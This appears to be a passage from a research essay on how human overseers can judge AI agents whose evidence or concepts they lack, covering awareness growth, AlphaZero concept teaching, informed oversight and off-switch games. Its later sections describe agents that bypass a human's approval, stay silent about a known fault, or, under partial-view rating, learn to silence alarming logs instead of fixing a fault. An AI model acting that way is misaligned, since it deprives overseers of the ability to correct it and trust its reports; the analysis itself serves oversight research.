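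Chakravarty and colleagues look for conditions that would settle the remaining probabilities. The main condition is act independence, which holds when the outcomes of different acts are unrelated, like the payouts of separate slot machines. It does not hold for the login system, because the tests and the customers use the same code. Even where it does hold, they assume that the person learns the probability of the new outcome along with discovering it.

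The ratio rule can also give two answers. So far, "works" has meant that the system works for customers, whatever the load. Suppose the chief executive only meant that it passes its tests, as in the space that mentions nothing else. The new possibility then comes entirely out of "works". With w at 0.30, she ends up with 0.60 for a system that really works, 0.30 for one that fails under load and 0.10 for one that fails in testing. The odds of passing the tests rather than failing them stay at 9 to 1, but the odds that the system really works rather than fails in testing are now 6 to 1. Karni and Vierø have theorems for both cases, one for adding new states beside the old ones and one for dividing each old state into several. To choose between them, she has to decide what she used to mean by "works", and she may never have settled that.

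Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, call these two kinds of growth expansion and refinement. They argue that the ratio rule is not a general requirement of rationality, because a new possibility can change how a person understands the old ones. Suppose a tester reported one failed login last month that nobody could reproduce, and the chief executive put it down to a typing mistake. Once she knows that some faults depend on timing, the report looks like evidence of a fault that testing sometimes catches. She should then raise the probability of "fails in testing" relative to "works", which changes the old ratio. Valenzuela-Stookey generalises Karni and Vierø's result to allow for discoveries that rule out an old possibility.

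These objections are about how people should revise their beliefs. Chakravarty and colleagues mention an experiment by Becker and colleagues on how people actually revise them, and its results are consistent with the rule.

In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to counterexamples by dividing the process into two stages. The person first reworks the set of possibilities, then extends her beliefs to the revised set. In the login case, explaining the concept belongs to the first stage, and weighing the evidence for the fault belongs to the second.

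The chief executive might have avoided some of this by keeping a third entry, "something else is wrong", from the start. Philosophers who think that ordinary Bayesianism cannot handle growing awareness argue that such catch-all entries are defective. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson) rejects this argument and treats all growth in awareness as refinement. Karni and Vierø (2016) likewise model people who expect to discover consequences they cannot yet imagine, and who assign those consequences a likelihood and a value.

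If the chief executive had a catch-all hypothesis that "something else is wrong", the agent's message could raise its probability from 0.05 to 0.5, and might even lead her to approve the shutdown. But she still wouldn't know how to interpret the tester's thousand clean logins, or what difference a quiet week would make. She would respond in the same way to any fault whose name she didn't recognise.

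### Distinctions a judge cannot draw

The plain explanation worked because the chief executive already had the ideas of testing, load and failure. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a way to describe judges, human or machine, who cannot tell certain situations apart. Each situation produces a percept, which is whatever the judge takes in from it, and the judge cannot distinguish situations that produce the same percept. Grouping situations by percept gives the judge's discrimination partition. Mahran compares this partition to a grid laid over the situations, where the judge sees only which cell a situation falls into.

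Mahran assumes that a judge's response depends on the situation only through the percept. The judge's verdict is therefore the same for every situation in a cell, because the same percept fed into the same procedure gives the same result. Within a cell, the judge's answer cannot vary with the value of the plan, so an agent in the off-switch game gains nothing by asking her there.

For example, suppose the chief executive gets a server log of a thousand successful logins, one after another, and a week later gets a log of a thousand successful logins at the same moment. She understands from each log that a thousand people logged in without trouble, so she gives the same verdict on both. An engineer would see that only the second log is strong evidence against a race condition.

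The example is simplified, because anyone could see that the logs differ by comparing them side by side, and Mahran counts every difference that could affect a judge's response. On a strict reading, the chief executive's cells may therefore separate situations that her judgement does not. Mahran allows for this by treating the ability to tell situations apart as necessary but not sufficient for doing a task well. A partition also doesn't record why a judge fails to separate two situations. An engineer who hasn't seen the logs cannot separate them either, but she only needs access to them, whereas the chief executive has already had access to both.

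If one judge cannot draw a distinction, another might. Mahran defines the join of two partitions as the coarsest partition that refines both. Two situations share a cell of the join exactly when they share a cell in each of the originals, so the join separates every pair that at least one judge separates. For example, if the chief executive logs in once and notices how long it takes, while an engineer reads the code for timing faults but does not measure speed, the join separates situations that either of them can tell apart.

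| State of the login system | What the chief executive notices | What the engineer notices |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Quick | No timing fault |
| Slow password check | Slow | No timing fault |
| Race condition | Quick | Timing fault |

The chief executive cannot tell a sound system from one with a race condition, and the engineer cannot tell a sound system from a slow one. Together they can tell all three apart. If the finance director also logs in once and notices the speed, the panel gains nothing, and ten more directors who did the same would add nothing either. Another judge helps the panel only by telling apart two situations that no current member can.

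The result concerns what a panel could tell apart if each member's perception were perfectly consistent. A second engineer with the same training adds no new distinction, but may still catch the first one's mistakes. The panel also has to pool what its members notice. If the directors decide by vote and the engineer has one vote among twelve, the panel can lose the distinction that only she can draw.

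### A missing word, a new combination or a new distinction

"She doesn't know what a race condition is" can describe three different states of mind, and the same message does something different in each.

The overseer may have the concept and lack only the word for it. For example, she may not know the term "race condition" but have seen two stockroom clerks reserve the same last item. The agent then only needs to tell her that two logins can collide in the same way. She already has this possibility in mind, so once she recognises it, she updates her probabilities as she would after any other report.

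The chief executive may know all the parts of a concept but never have put them together, or may have thought the combination impossible. Karni and Vierø describe French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about standing water and yellow fever, but did not conceive that one led to the other. The chief executive is in a similar position if she has always taken clean tests to mean that the system works for customers. One sentence from the agent can make her aware of the new possibility, but she must still judge how likely it is.

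Or the chief executive may lack a distinction the decision depends on. Even after hearing that the system can pass its tests and fail under load, she may find a thousand logins in a row as reassuring as a thousand at once. Telling her again, or more firmly, that the code contains a race condition won't teach her the difference. Mahran draws a comparable line for language models. If the bare model is the judge, a prompt is one more input and leaves its partition unchanged, whereas fine-tuning trains the model further and so produces a different judge. The line is less clear for people, since a good explanation can both inform and teach. Still, a bare report is closer to a prompt, and to draw the distinction she needs something closer to training, like the teaching in experiments where people learned concepts from machines.

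## Teaching the overseer a missing concept

In one such experiment, four chess grandmasters, all winners of world championship titles, studied ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues first reported the results in a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives the number of puzzles behind each percentage and the results by concept.

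The chief executive can ask an engineer what a race condition is, but nobody could explain the new ideas to the grandmasters, because the researchers looked for ideas that appeared in AlphaZero's games and not in human ones.

### Extracting a concept from AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. For a given position, the network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. The search uses these estimates to explore sequences of moves and replies, and picks the sequence with the best rating. As the network processes a position, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The two layers the researchers used have 16,384 activations each.

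Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a vector, a list of weights with one weight for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position. To find a vector, they compare the line of play that AlphaZero chose with a line that it explored and rated lower. If the chosen line builds up some concept, the concept should score higher along it. They therefore solve

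minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where v is the vector, z⁺ₜ holds the activations after t moves of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ holds those after t moves of the lower-rated line. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of all the weights. Keeping this sum small pushes most weights to zero, which strips out activations that have nothing to do with the concept.

Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values 5, 2 and 1 on the chosen line and 1, 2 and 3 on the other. The vector (1, 0, 0) meets the condition because it scores 5 on the chosen line and 1 on the other, while (0, 0, 1) fails because it scores 1 and 3. A vector of zeros also meets the condition as written, so a working version has to require some margin. The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall, and a computer can find it reliably.

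For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. They also add lower-rated lines that branch off later in the sequence, because a vector may fit a single comparison by chance.

Many of the resulting vectors are useless for teaching. Some represent ideas people already know, and others apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore filtered them twice.

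The researchers first checked whether another AI could learn the concept. As the student, they used the latest version of AlphaZero saved during training that agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The student had to understand chess already, because a blank network could not learn the game from so few positions. The researchers split the illustrative positions at random into two sets, trained the student to imitate the finished program on one, and counted how often the two agreed on the other. After 50 passes through a small set of positions, the student played the concept as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 further rounds of ordinary training.

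As a control, they trained a copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. The student trained on the concept also did better on random positions, so some of what it learned must have been general chess skill. This stage, including the search for a student that did not already know the concept, eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues fed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and measured how many independent directions each set of activations spanned. AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions in one of the two layers and 6,771 in the other, compared with 7,857 and 6,544 for the human games. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions of each set, and kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games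 gave the more accurate reconstruction however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every thousand candidates survived both filters.

The novelty filter compares a concept with how AlphaZero's network represents the moves people have played, so an idea that grandmasters know but seldom play could pass as new. The researchers acknowledge that novelty is partly subjective and that a new chess idea will usually be related to old ones.

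### Three phases with four grandmasters

Each grandmaster received a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each test. Each puzzle was a chess position whose solution was AlphaZero's move. In the first phase, the players had two hours to solve the puzzles unaided. In the second, they spent an hour studying the same puzzles alongside the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they had two hours to solve new puzzles on the same concepts.

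The researchers split the puzzles between the two tests at random. They never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated and gave no explanation in words. According to the preprint, they counted a right move backed by wrong reasoning as wrong, which guards against lucky guesses but makes the scoring partly a matter of judgement.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further, to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn has moved and Black's king is more exposed. Several moves later, White can give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop. This sacrifice gives White the better position if Black's pawn has moved, but a losing one if it has not. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none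 of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

The journal version gives the fourth player's second score as 7 of 15, but it also reports a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16 and the preprint's 44%.

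### How much the scores show

All four players improved, but together they solved only 11 more puzzles, five of them by one player. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would have risen about 5.5% of the time.

The journal version gives the average gain per concept as 0.85 puzzles with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. With eight rises, two falls and a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across 13 concepts must be at least about 0.3. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is suggestive, whereas an error of 0.12 would make chance a very unlikely explanation. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and ask for a larger study.

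The lack of a control group is a more serious problem. After an hour of looking at AlphaZero's solutions, players may simply have learned to distrust the natural move and look for a strange one. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but expect it to matter less for champions, who look for unobvious moves all the time. They could have tested it by teaching some players from random AlphaZero positions, as they did with the student network. The network's general improvement suggests that those players might have improved too.

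All the puzzles in the final test came from concepts the player had studied. The researchers did not deliberately include puzzles where the concept did not apply, so a player who overused it would have lost little. An overseer also needs to recognise when a concept is irrelevant. If the chief executive learned about race conditions and then blamed one for every login failure, she would approve shutdowns that do no good.

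The players also had to find AlphaZero's move, whereas an overseer judges a move that someone else proposes. Judging may be easier, since the grandmasters called ideas they had missed "clever" once they saw them. But people can admire a plan without being able to tell it from a bad one. A more direct test of oversight would mix AlphaZero's plans with plausible but losing ones and ask the players which to approve.

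The researchers counted an answer as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero. This is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero is much stronger than any person and the researchers could play a position out to see who wins. Outside chess, an overseer who learns to agree with the agent has learned something useful only if the agent is right.

The filters also affect how far the result extends. The players saw only concepts that another AI had learned from examples, and they still made no progress on five of the 13. According to the journal version, the concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that go against established principles of play. The grandmasters already knew what a queen sacrifice is and what it means to provoke a pawn move. They were like the French doctors in Panama, who knew about standing water and yellow fever but had never connected them. The study gives less reason to expect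 success with a learner who lacks the component ideas.

### A test with known answers

Researchers at the University of Wisconsin, Madison, developed the Game of Hidden Rules, in which the experimenter writes the rule and so does not need to treat a machine's choices as the correct ones. *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules* (Mathew, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a board of 36 squares with nine pieces of various shapes and colours and a bucket at each corner. A player moves the pieces into buckets one at a time and learns only whether the game accepts each move. The rule might send each colour to its own bucket, depend on where the piece stands, or require the player to fill the buckets in a certain order.

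Mathew and colleagues mainly study AI learners whose input includes the current board and the six most recent successful moves. Preliminary runs with only the current board did not reproduce the learning. One accepted move cannot show a rule about the order of the buckets, just as one failed login cannot show that the fault depends on timing. The chief executive would need to see several cases side by side.

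Mathew and colleagues also compare records of human players who had help from a bot with records of those who did not. A player can fill the buckets correctly by copying a bot that knows the rule, so to find out whether the player has learned it, an experimenter has to take the bot away and set out a new board. A different rule of the same kind would be a harder test, and they study this sort of transfer in their AI learners. An overseer's training could follow the same pattern, using faults that engineers plant in a copy of the login system.

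### New words for a machine's concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples alone. Schut and colleagues tried to describe one of the concepts in words but concede that their description may not capture it. They add that any description will make a new idea sound like old ones, because words already have meanings, and that a truly new concept may need a new term.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people should coin such terms for the concepts of AI systems. It compares them to chess terms like "fork" and "pin", which save players from describing the arrangement of pieces each time. A useful word is neither too detailed nor too broad. "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is true but too general to predict a move, while a complete record of the network's calculations is too specific to apply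 to the next position. Similarly, "a bug" is too general to help the chief executive, and a printout of the login code is too detailed.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that existing words are not enough. They accept that a long enough description may be able to express any concept, but say that long descriptions are hard to use and combine. Someone who had to describe a house each time could not easily talk about a houseboat or a courthouse. They also grant that a name alone doesn't give someone an understanding of the concept. The concept has to be something the learner is ready to understand, which they explain with the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of things a learner can do with guidance but not yet alone.

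*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord et al., 2025) describes a way to add a new word to a language model. A model represents each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers invent a word, give it the embedding of an existing neutral word, and then train only that embedding, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Each training example is a question that ends by requesting the kind of answer the new word stands for, such as a single sentence, followed by an answer of that kind. Training makes such answers more probable, both in absolute terms and compared with the model's usual answers. For most of the experiments, the researchers used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, and trained each word on 700 questions with three answers apiece.

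The researchers then asked Gemma what the word meant. Gemma could often define it, despite having seen only examples of the word in use. It said the word for deliberately incorrect answers referred to "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". For fuller descriptions, the researchers asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condense the replies into one instruction.

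A model might make up its account of its own concept, so the researchers checked the account with what they call plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the request with the model's description and measured how far the model's behaviour changed. On their scale, 0% means the model answers as it normally does and 100% means its answers match the training examples.

| Concept | New word | Full description | Best one-word synonym |
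|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering answers | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The full descriptions steer the model nearly as well as the trained words, but they may not inform a person. The description that scored 127% consists of instructions to be confused or unhelpful, to reply with a random word from a small list, and perhaps to make spelling mistakes. These instructions produce wrong answers, but a reader would be unlikely to guess from them that the concept was simply "incorrect".

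The one-word synonyms are even harder to interpret. Gemma had learned a new word for one-sentence answers, and when asked for synonyms of that word, it included "lack". When the researchers then added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, the average length of Gemma's replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini-2.5-Flash from 37 sentences to 4, although nobody had trained Gemini on the new word. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they reliably produce the behaviour in machines but people see no connection between the two.

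Other synonyms appear to come from the words the researchers started with. They started the word for short answers from the embedding of "accurate", and the model gave "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical" as synonyms. They started the word for frequent use of "like" from "single", and the model gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Even so, "precise" moved the model about halfway towards short answers. A person who read the list and concluded that the concept was precision would be wrong, and the plug-in score would not reveal the mistake.

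The researchers could notice these oddities because they had chosen the concepts and so knew what each word was supposed to mean. If a word stood for a concept that only the machine had, nobody could compare the description with the concept itself. A plug-in test with people could help. Someone who has never seen the examples would read the description and then sort new answers by whether they fit the concept. If they sort as well as people who learned from the examples, the description has conveyed the concept.

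Hewitt and colleagues also compared trained words with examples placed in the request. They used three concepts: short answers, answers containing more numbers, and answers to which a stronger model, Gemini, assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. With five examples in the request, the small model gave short answers 92% of the time, compared with 74% with a trained word. Higher probability under Gemini has no everyday equivalent, and for that concept the examples worked 28% of the time and the trained word 67%. So for this model, a few examples were enough to point to a concept it already had, while an unfamiliar one took training. This is weak evidence about people, but it fits the difference between recognising two stockroom clerks in a new guise and learning to see why a thousand logins in a row prove little.

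### Whether a busy overseer resembles a grandmaster

Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters as pupils because they suspected that only experts at the limit of human knowledge could learn AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts. The grandmasters already had the component ideas and could follow AlphaZero's lines move by move without help. The researchers warn that other learners may need other methods, so an overseer with no training in the subject might learn nothing from the same examples.

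The chief executive knows less about software than the grandmasters knew about chess, but her concept is much easier to learn. Thousands of engineers understand race conditions and can explain them, whereas nobody could do this for AlphaZero's ideas. An engineer can also check the chief executive's answers without relying on the agent. The head of engineering is in a position more like the grandmasters' when the agent reports a kind of fault that no engineer has described before. She has the background to learn from examples, but no textbook covers the fault and no colleague can correct her.

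The grandmasters also had time to learn, and each spent five hours on three or four concepts, including the tests, or 75 to 100 minutes per concept. If an agent made ten requests a week, each resting on a different unfamiliar concept, lessons at that rate would take the chief executive 12 to 17 hours a week. Teaching therefore makes most sense for concepts that will come up again. For a single request, it may be easier to add someone to the panel who already has the concept, or to describe the consequences instead.

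A lesson on race conditions could begin with pairs of cases that differ only in timing. Two stockroom clerks reserve the last item a minute apart, and then at the same moment. The tester's thousand logins arrive one after another, and then all at once. Each time, the chief executive predicts the result before seeing it. Schut and colleagues suggest something similar for future studies, where players would try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies to learn why it had rejected those moves.

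The test should use cases she has not seen, and some should have a cause other than a race condition, such as the slow password check. Four cases are too few, because someone guessing yes or no at random gets all four right one time in 16. With eight, the chance is one in 256. An engineer should choose the cases, or draw them at random from a larger set as Schut and colleagues did. If the agent chose both the lesson and the test, it could teach her a false idea of race conditions and then confirm that she had learned it.

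If the overseer sorts the cases correctly, she understands what the agent is claiming about the login system, but she still has only the agent's word that the fault is there.

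## How evidence only the agent can see affects the decision

An agent's evidence can be hidden from its overseer in three ways.

There may be too much evidence for the overseer to read. If the agent has read all 200,000 lines of a login system's code, an engineer could check any one page, but no person could read all of it by this evening.

The overseer may be unable to inspect the evidence. Tong's warehouse robot detects the failing shelf bracket with depth cameras and force sensors, and the operator on the floor can't see their readings. The overseer also can't inspect an event that left no trace, such as two logins that collided at three in the morning and weren't recorded, or a confidential file that the agent is allowed to read but not share.

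The evidence may also exist only in the agent's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, where much of what an AI system learns is stored. After training on millions of programs, an agent may judge that a piece of code resembles code that fails, yet be unable to name a single example. It then has no record to show the overseer, even if it is willing to share its evidence and the overseer has time to review it.

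### Informed oversight

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, illustrates the problem with an agent that has to draw an original picture and learns to do whatever its overseer judges to be good. If the agent copies an existing picture with a few changes, the overseer may approve the result even if she is more intelligent than the agent. The agent needed only one picture to copy from, but she would have to compare the drawing with every existing picture to be sure it was original.

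Christiano concludes that the overseer needs more than intelligence: she has to know at least as much as the agent about how good this particular action is. If she does, the agent's best way to earn a good judgement is to act well; otherwise, it may do better by exploiting what she can't see. The computation that produced the action is evidence about the action, and by default only the agent has it. Christiano calls the problem of getting that knowledge to the overseer "informed oversight".

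An agent's evidence is harder to show to its overseer when it is stored only in the agent's weights. If the agent consulted a painting while it drew, its designers can show the overseer which one, but if it memorised the painting during training, no record identifies the source.

If the overseer marked down every action whose rationale she couldn't follow, she would block some good actions, since an action can work reliably for reasons that are very hard to discover. It is also unclear where she would draw the line, because every action has some consequences she understands and others she doesn't. Designers could instead train the agent to explain itself, but an honest explanation of the copied picture would lower the agent's mark, so its incentives to inform her and to please her would conflict.

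### The File Deletion Game

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) examines how hidden evidence affects the decision when the agent has no wish to please or mislead anyone. As in the original off-switch game, the agent can act, switch itself off or wait. The original assumes that the human knows everything the agent knows, but here each player sees only part of the situation. Both want the same outcome.

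In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The agent has obtained code for the job that is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. Only the agent knows which. If nobody runs the code, the payoff is 0. Otherwise it is:

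| Her version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes version 1.0, while legacy code on version 2.0 merely fails to delete the files.

Suppose the agent always waits for her. On version 1.0 she faces +3 or −5 with equal chances, an average of −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0 she faces −1 or +5, an average of +2, so she approves. The four combinations are equally likely, so the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

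The agent can do better by running legacy code without asking and waiting for the human's decision only when the code is modern. She follows the same rule as before, refusing on 1.0 and approving on 2.0. The payoff is now (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal pair of policies. The agent therefore bypasses the human half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and it shares her goals.

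The agent gains by bypassing her on version 1.0, where she would have refused good legacy code for fear that it was modern. It loses nothing on version 2.0, where she would have approved the legacy code anyway. If the agent told her which code it had, she could approve the two good combinations and refuse the two bad ones, for a payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Always waiting therefore yields only half of what the pair could achieve by sharing what they know, and the best policy without sharing yields seven-eighths.

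Here a one-word message would be enough. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent can send as many different messages as there are things it might have observed, there is an optimal arrangement in which it always waits for the human. That covers this example, where there are only two kinds of code to tell apart. With a large codebase, the agent would have to compress what it saw, and if the evidence exists only inside the agent, it may have nothing to send except a verdict.

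### When better information leads to fewer requests

Garber and colleagues call a player's observation redundant if it adds no information about the situation beyond what the other player has observed. There is an optimal arrangement in which the agent always waits for the human if the agent's observations are redundant, and one in which it never waits if the human's are. These results require only that one player knows everything relevant to the decision that the other knows, even if neither knows everything.

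The chief executive's observations are not redundant as long as only she knows when the sale begins and how much she would mind losing an evening's orders. If the agent could read the sales calendar and predict her preferences, it would have no reason in the model to ask her.

Informing the human better does not always make the agent ask more. Garber and colleagues show this with a variant of the game that has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two types of code, A and B.

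| Her version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If she sees only the first digit of her version number, the agent does best to ask before running either code. She approves on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, and the expected payoff is 1. If she sees the whole number, she can tell 1.0, where code B is a disaster, from 1.1, where it works well, but she can use this only if she knows that the code is B. The agent lets her know by asking only about B and running A without asking, which raises the payoff to 4/3. Asking about both would give 7/6, so always asking is no longer the best policy.

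An agent that knows less may also ask less. Suppose an agent releases software updates and can see which ones touch the login code. It asks the chief executive about those, because she knows whether a sale is on. If it can no longer tell which updates those are, and most updates are harmless, it has no particular reason to bother her and releases them all. This example assumes that asking has a small drawback, but Garber and colleagues prove that the effect can occur even when asking has none.

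Letting the agent say more can also make it wait less often. For any number of available messages, Garber and colleagues construct a game in which one extra message turns an agent that always waits into one that hardly ever does. When both players play optimally, more information or more messages can raise the payoff but never lower it. Each of these changes alters the set of situations in which the two can arrange for the action to go ahead, and under the best new arrangement the agent may wait more often or less.

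Garber and colleagues argue that how often the agent waits matters in addition to the payoff, because a payoff function may leave out part of what the human wants. The chief executive, for example, might value having the last word on her company's systems, which a table of sales gained and lost would not record. The researchers leave open whether games like these arise often in practice. Their proofs show that the effects are possible, so a designer can't assume that the agent will consult a better-informed overseer more often.

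### A request she has no reason to heed

In the File Deletion Game, the human can learn something from the agent's request because she knows when the agent makes one. Tong examines what happens when the human draws no conclusion from the request. The example is the warehouse robot, which proposes a fast retrieval from a shelf whose bracket may be failing.

| Outcome | Value to the operator | Probability if the bracket is failing | Probability if it is sound |
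|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples and blocks the aisle | −1000 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Item drops, minor spill | −700 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Normal retrieval, instability later | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 30% faster, no incident | +500 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Faster, slightly misaligned | +200 | 0 | 0.15 |

On average, the retrieval is worth −840 if the bracket is failing and +430 if it is sound, and stopping it is worth 0. Tong applies the same figures to the chief executive and the rewrite of the login system. They also fit the version in which the code is already running. In that version, leaving the logins up is worth −840 if the code contains the race condition and +430 if it is sound, and the evening's shutdown is worth 0.

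Before hearing from the agent, she puts the probability of the fault at 0.30. Leaving the logins up is then worth 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49 to her, so she leaves them up. If a request from the agent doesn't change that probability, she still leaves them up. Tong also charges 100 for each request, for the interruption. An agent that expects her to leave them up anyway will keep quiet to avoid the charge, even though it knows about the fault. Everyone has acted rationally by their own lights, and the company then loses 840 on average.

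She should stop when 430 × (1 − p) is less than 840 × p, where p is the probability she gives the fault. This happens when p is above 430/1270, or about 0.34. She starts at 0.30, so she needs very little persuading to stop.

Whether the agent's report changes the overseer's decision depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the fault exists than if it doesn't. Her initial odds of a fault are 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43. The odds at which her decision changes are 430 to 840, or about 0.51. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 1.19, so a report with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 is enough. For example, a warning would be just strong enough if the agent warned her in 60% of cases with a fault and 50% of cases without one.

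Changing her decision is not the same as improving it much, though. Averaging over all the cases, and leaving out the cost of the request, a report of each quality is worth this much to her if she stops whenever the agent warns her:

| The agent warns her | Likelihood ratio | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Never | none | 49 |
| In 60% of faulty cases, 50% of sound ones | 1.2 | 49.7 |
| In 90% of faulty cases, 10% of sound ones | 9 | 245.7 |
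| In every faulty case and no sound one | unlimited | 301 |

The barely sufficient report adds less than one unit, because it makes her stop nearly as often for sound code as for faulty code. If the agent warned her every time, obeying would leave her with 0, and she would do better to ignore the warnings. So weak evidence can change the decision of an overseer near her threshold, and an agent that warns too readily can leave her nearly as badly off as one that never warns.

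The figure of 1.2 also depends heavily on how common she initially thinks such a fault is. If she thought one system in ten had it, she would need a likelihood ratio of about 4.6, and at one in a hundred, about 51. Faults that a non-specialist has hardly heard of are likely to have initial probabilities in that range.

Tong contrasts the overseer who ignores requests with a team that has agreed beforehand that the agent asks only when it has found a fault. The overseer then knows from a request that there is a fault, so her starting probability no longer affects the decision. The agent's only remaining doubt is whether she minds the fault or would want to go ahead anyway. In the example, it gives a probability of 0.5 to her minding. Asking is worthwhile as long as that probability exceeds 100/840, or about 0.12. Compared with never asking, the agreement is worth 0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) =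 96 on average.

The operator may also discover a fault herself. In the warehouse, nine out of ten retrievals from a failing shelf end in an accident that could not happen with a sound one, so she learns that the shelf is failing after losing a stack or two. When the outcomes under a fault look more like ordinary bad luck, she needs to see more of them. Tong shows that the expected number grows roughly in inverse proportion to how much she learns from each one. The agent can also accept the loss from making a request that it knows she will ignore today, so that she takes it into account tomorrow. This speeds up her learning only if she eventually realises that the agent makes requests when something is wrong and not at other times.

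### What these models take for granted

Tong's agent can carry out its proposal or ask about it, but it cannot withdraw it. With the example's numbers, an agent that had found the fault and cared about the team's payoff would usually do best to silently drop the rewrite. It would go ahead only if the type of person who doesn't mind the fault valued the rewrite at more than 840. The harm therefore arises partly because Tong leaves out the option to withdraw. The harm is harder to avoid in the chief executive's case, because the faulty code is already running and doing nothing won't prevent the failures.

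Tong's model also includes only harm that the overseer sees, such as toppled stacks and failed logins. A fault that quietly exposed customers' passwords would never appear on her dashboard, and experience would not correct her.

Both models give the human and the agent a shared payoff, so the agent has no reason to deceive her. If their goals differ, she has to consider the agent's motive for sending a message, and the results about free communication no longer apply. Garber and colleagues also assume that asking the human does not lower the payoff. They cite Freedman and Gleave, who found that the original off-switch game's main results also depend on this assumption.

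The File Deletion Game assumes a rational human, which is a demanding requirement. Garber and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for large games. They therefore also study a human who decides from her own observation and ignores the agent's request. Experiments suggest that people who can't coordinate beforehand often reason in a similarly simple way. The paper's counterintuitive results still hold with this human, and giving her more information can now also lower the payoff. A new fact may change her decision from refusing to approving in just the case where the agent's request, which she ignores, was evidence that she should refuse.

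The assumption that both players know the structure of the game fits the chief executive worst. It requires her to know which faults are possible, how likely each is and under what circumstances the agent asks. If she has never thought of faults that appear only under load, she has no prior probability of 0.30 to update with a likelihood ratio.

### When people train the agent on what they can see

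Developers have to train an agent to share its overseer's goals, and hidden evidence interferes with that training too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a system's outputs, and developers train the system to produce outputs that people would rate highly. If the raters see only part of what the system did, the training rewards whatever looks good in that part.

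Suppose a coding agent can repair the login fault, which is worth 10, but the repair leaves some alarming messages in the server log. A rater who sees only the log gives it a 6. The agent could instead leave the fault in place and silence the log, which is worth −5, but the rater sees a clean log and gives it an 8. Training on these ratings pushes the agent towards silencing the log, although nobody wanted that and the rater judged sensibly from what she saw. A rater who could inspect the code would have rated the repair higher.

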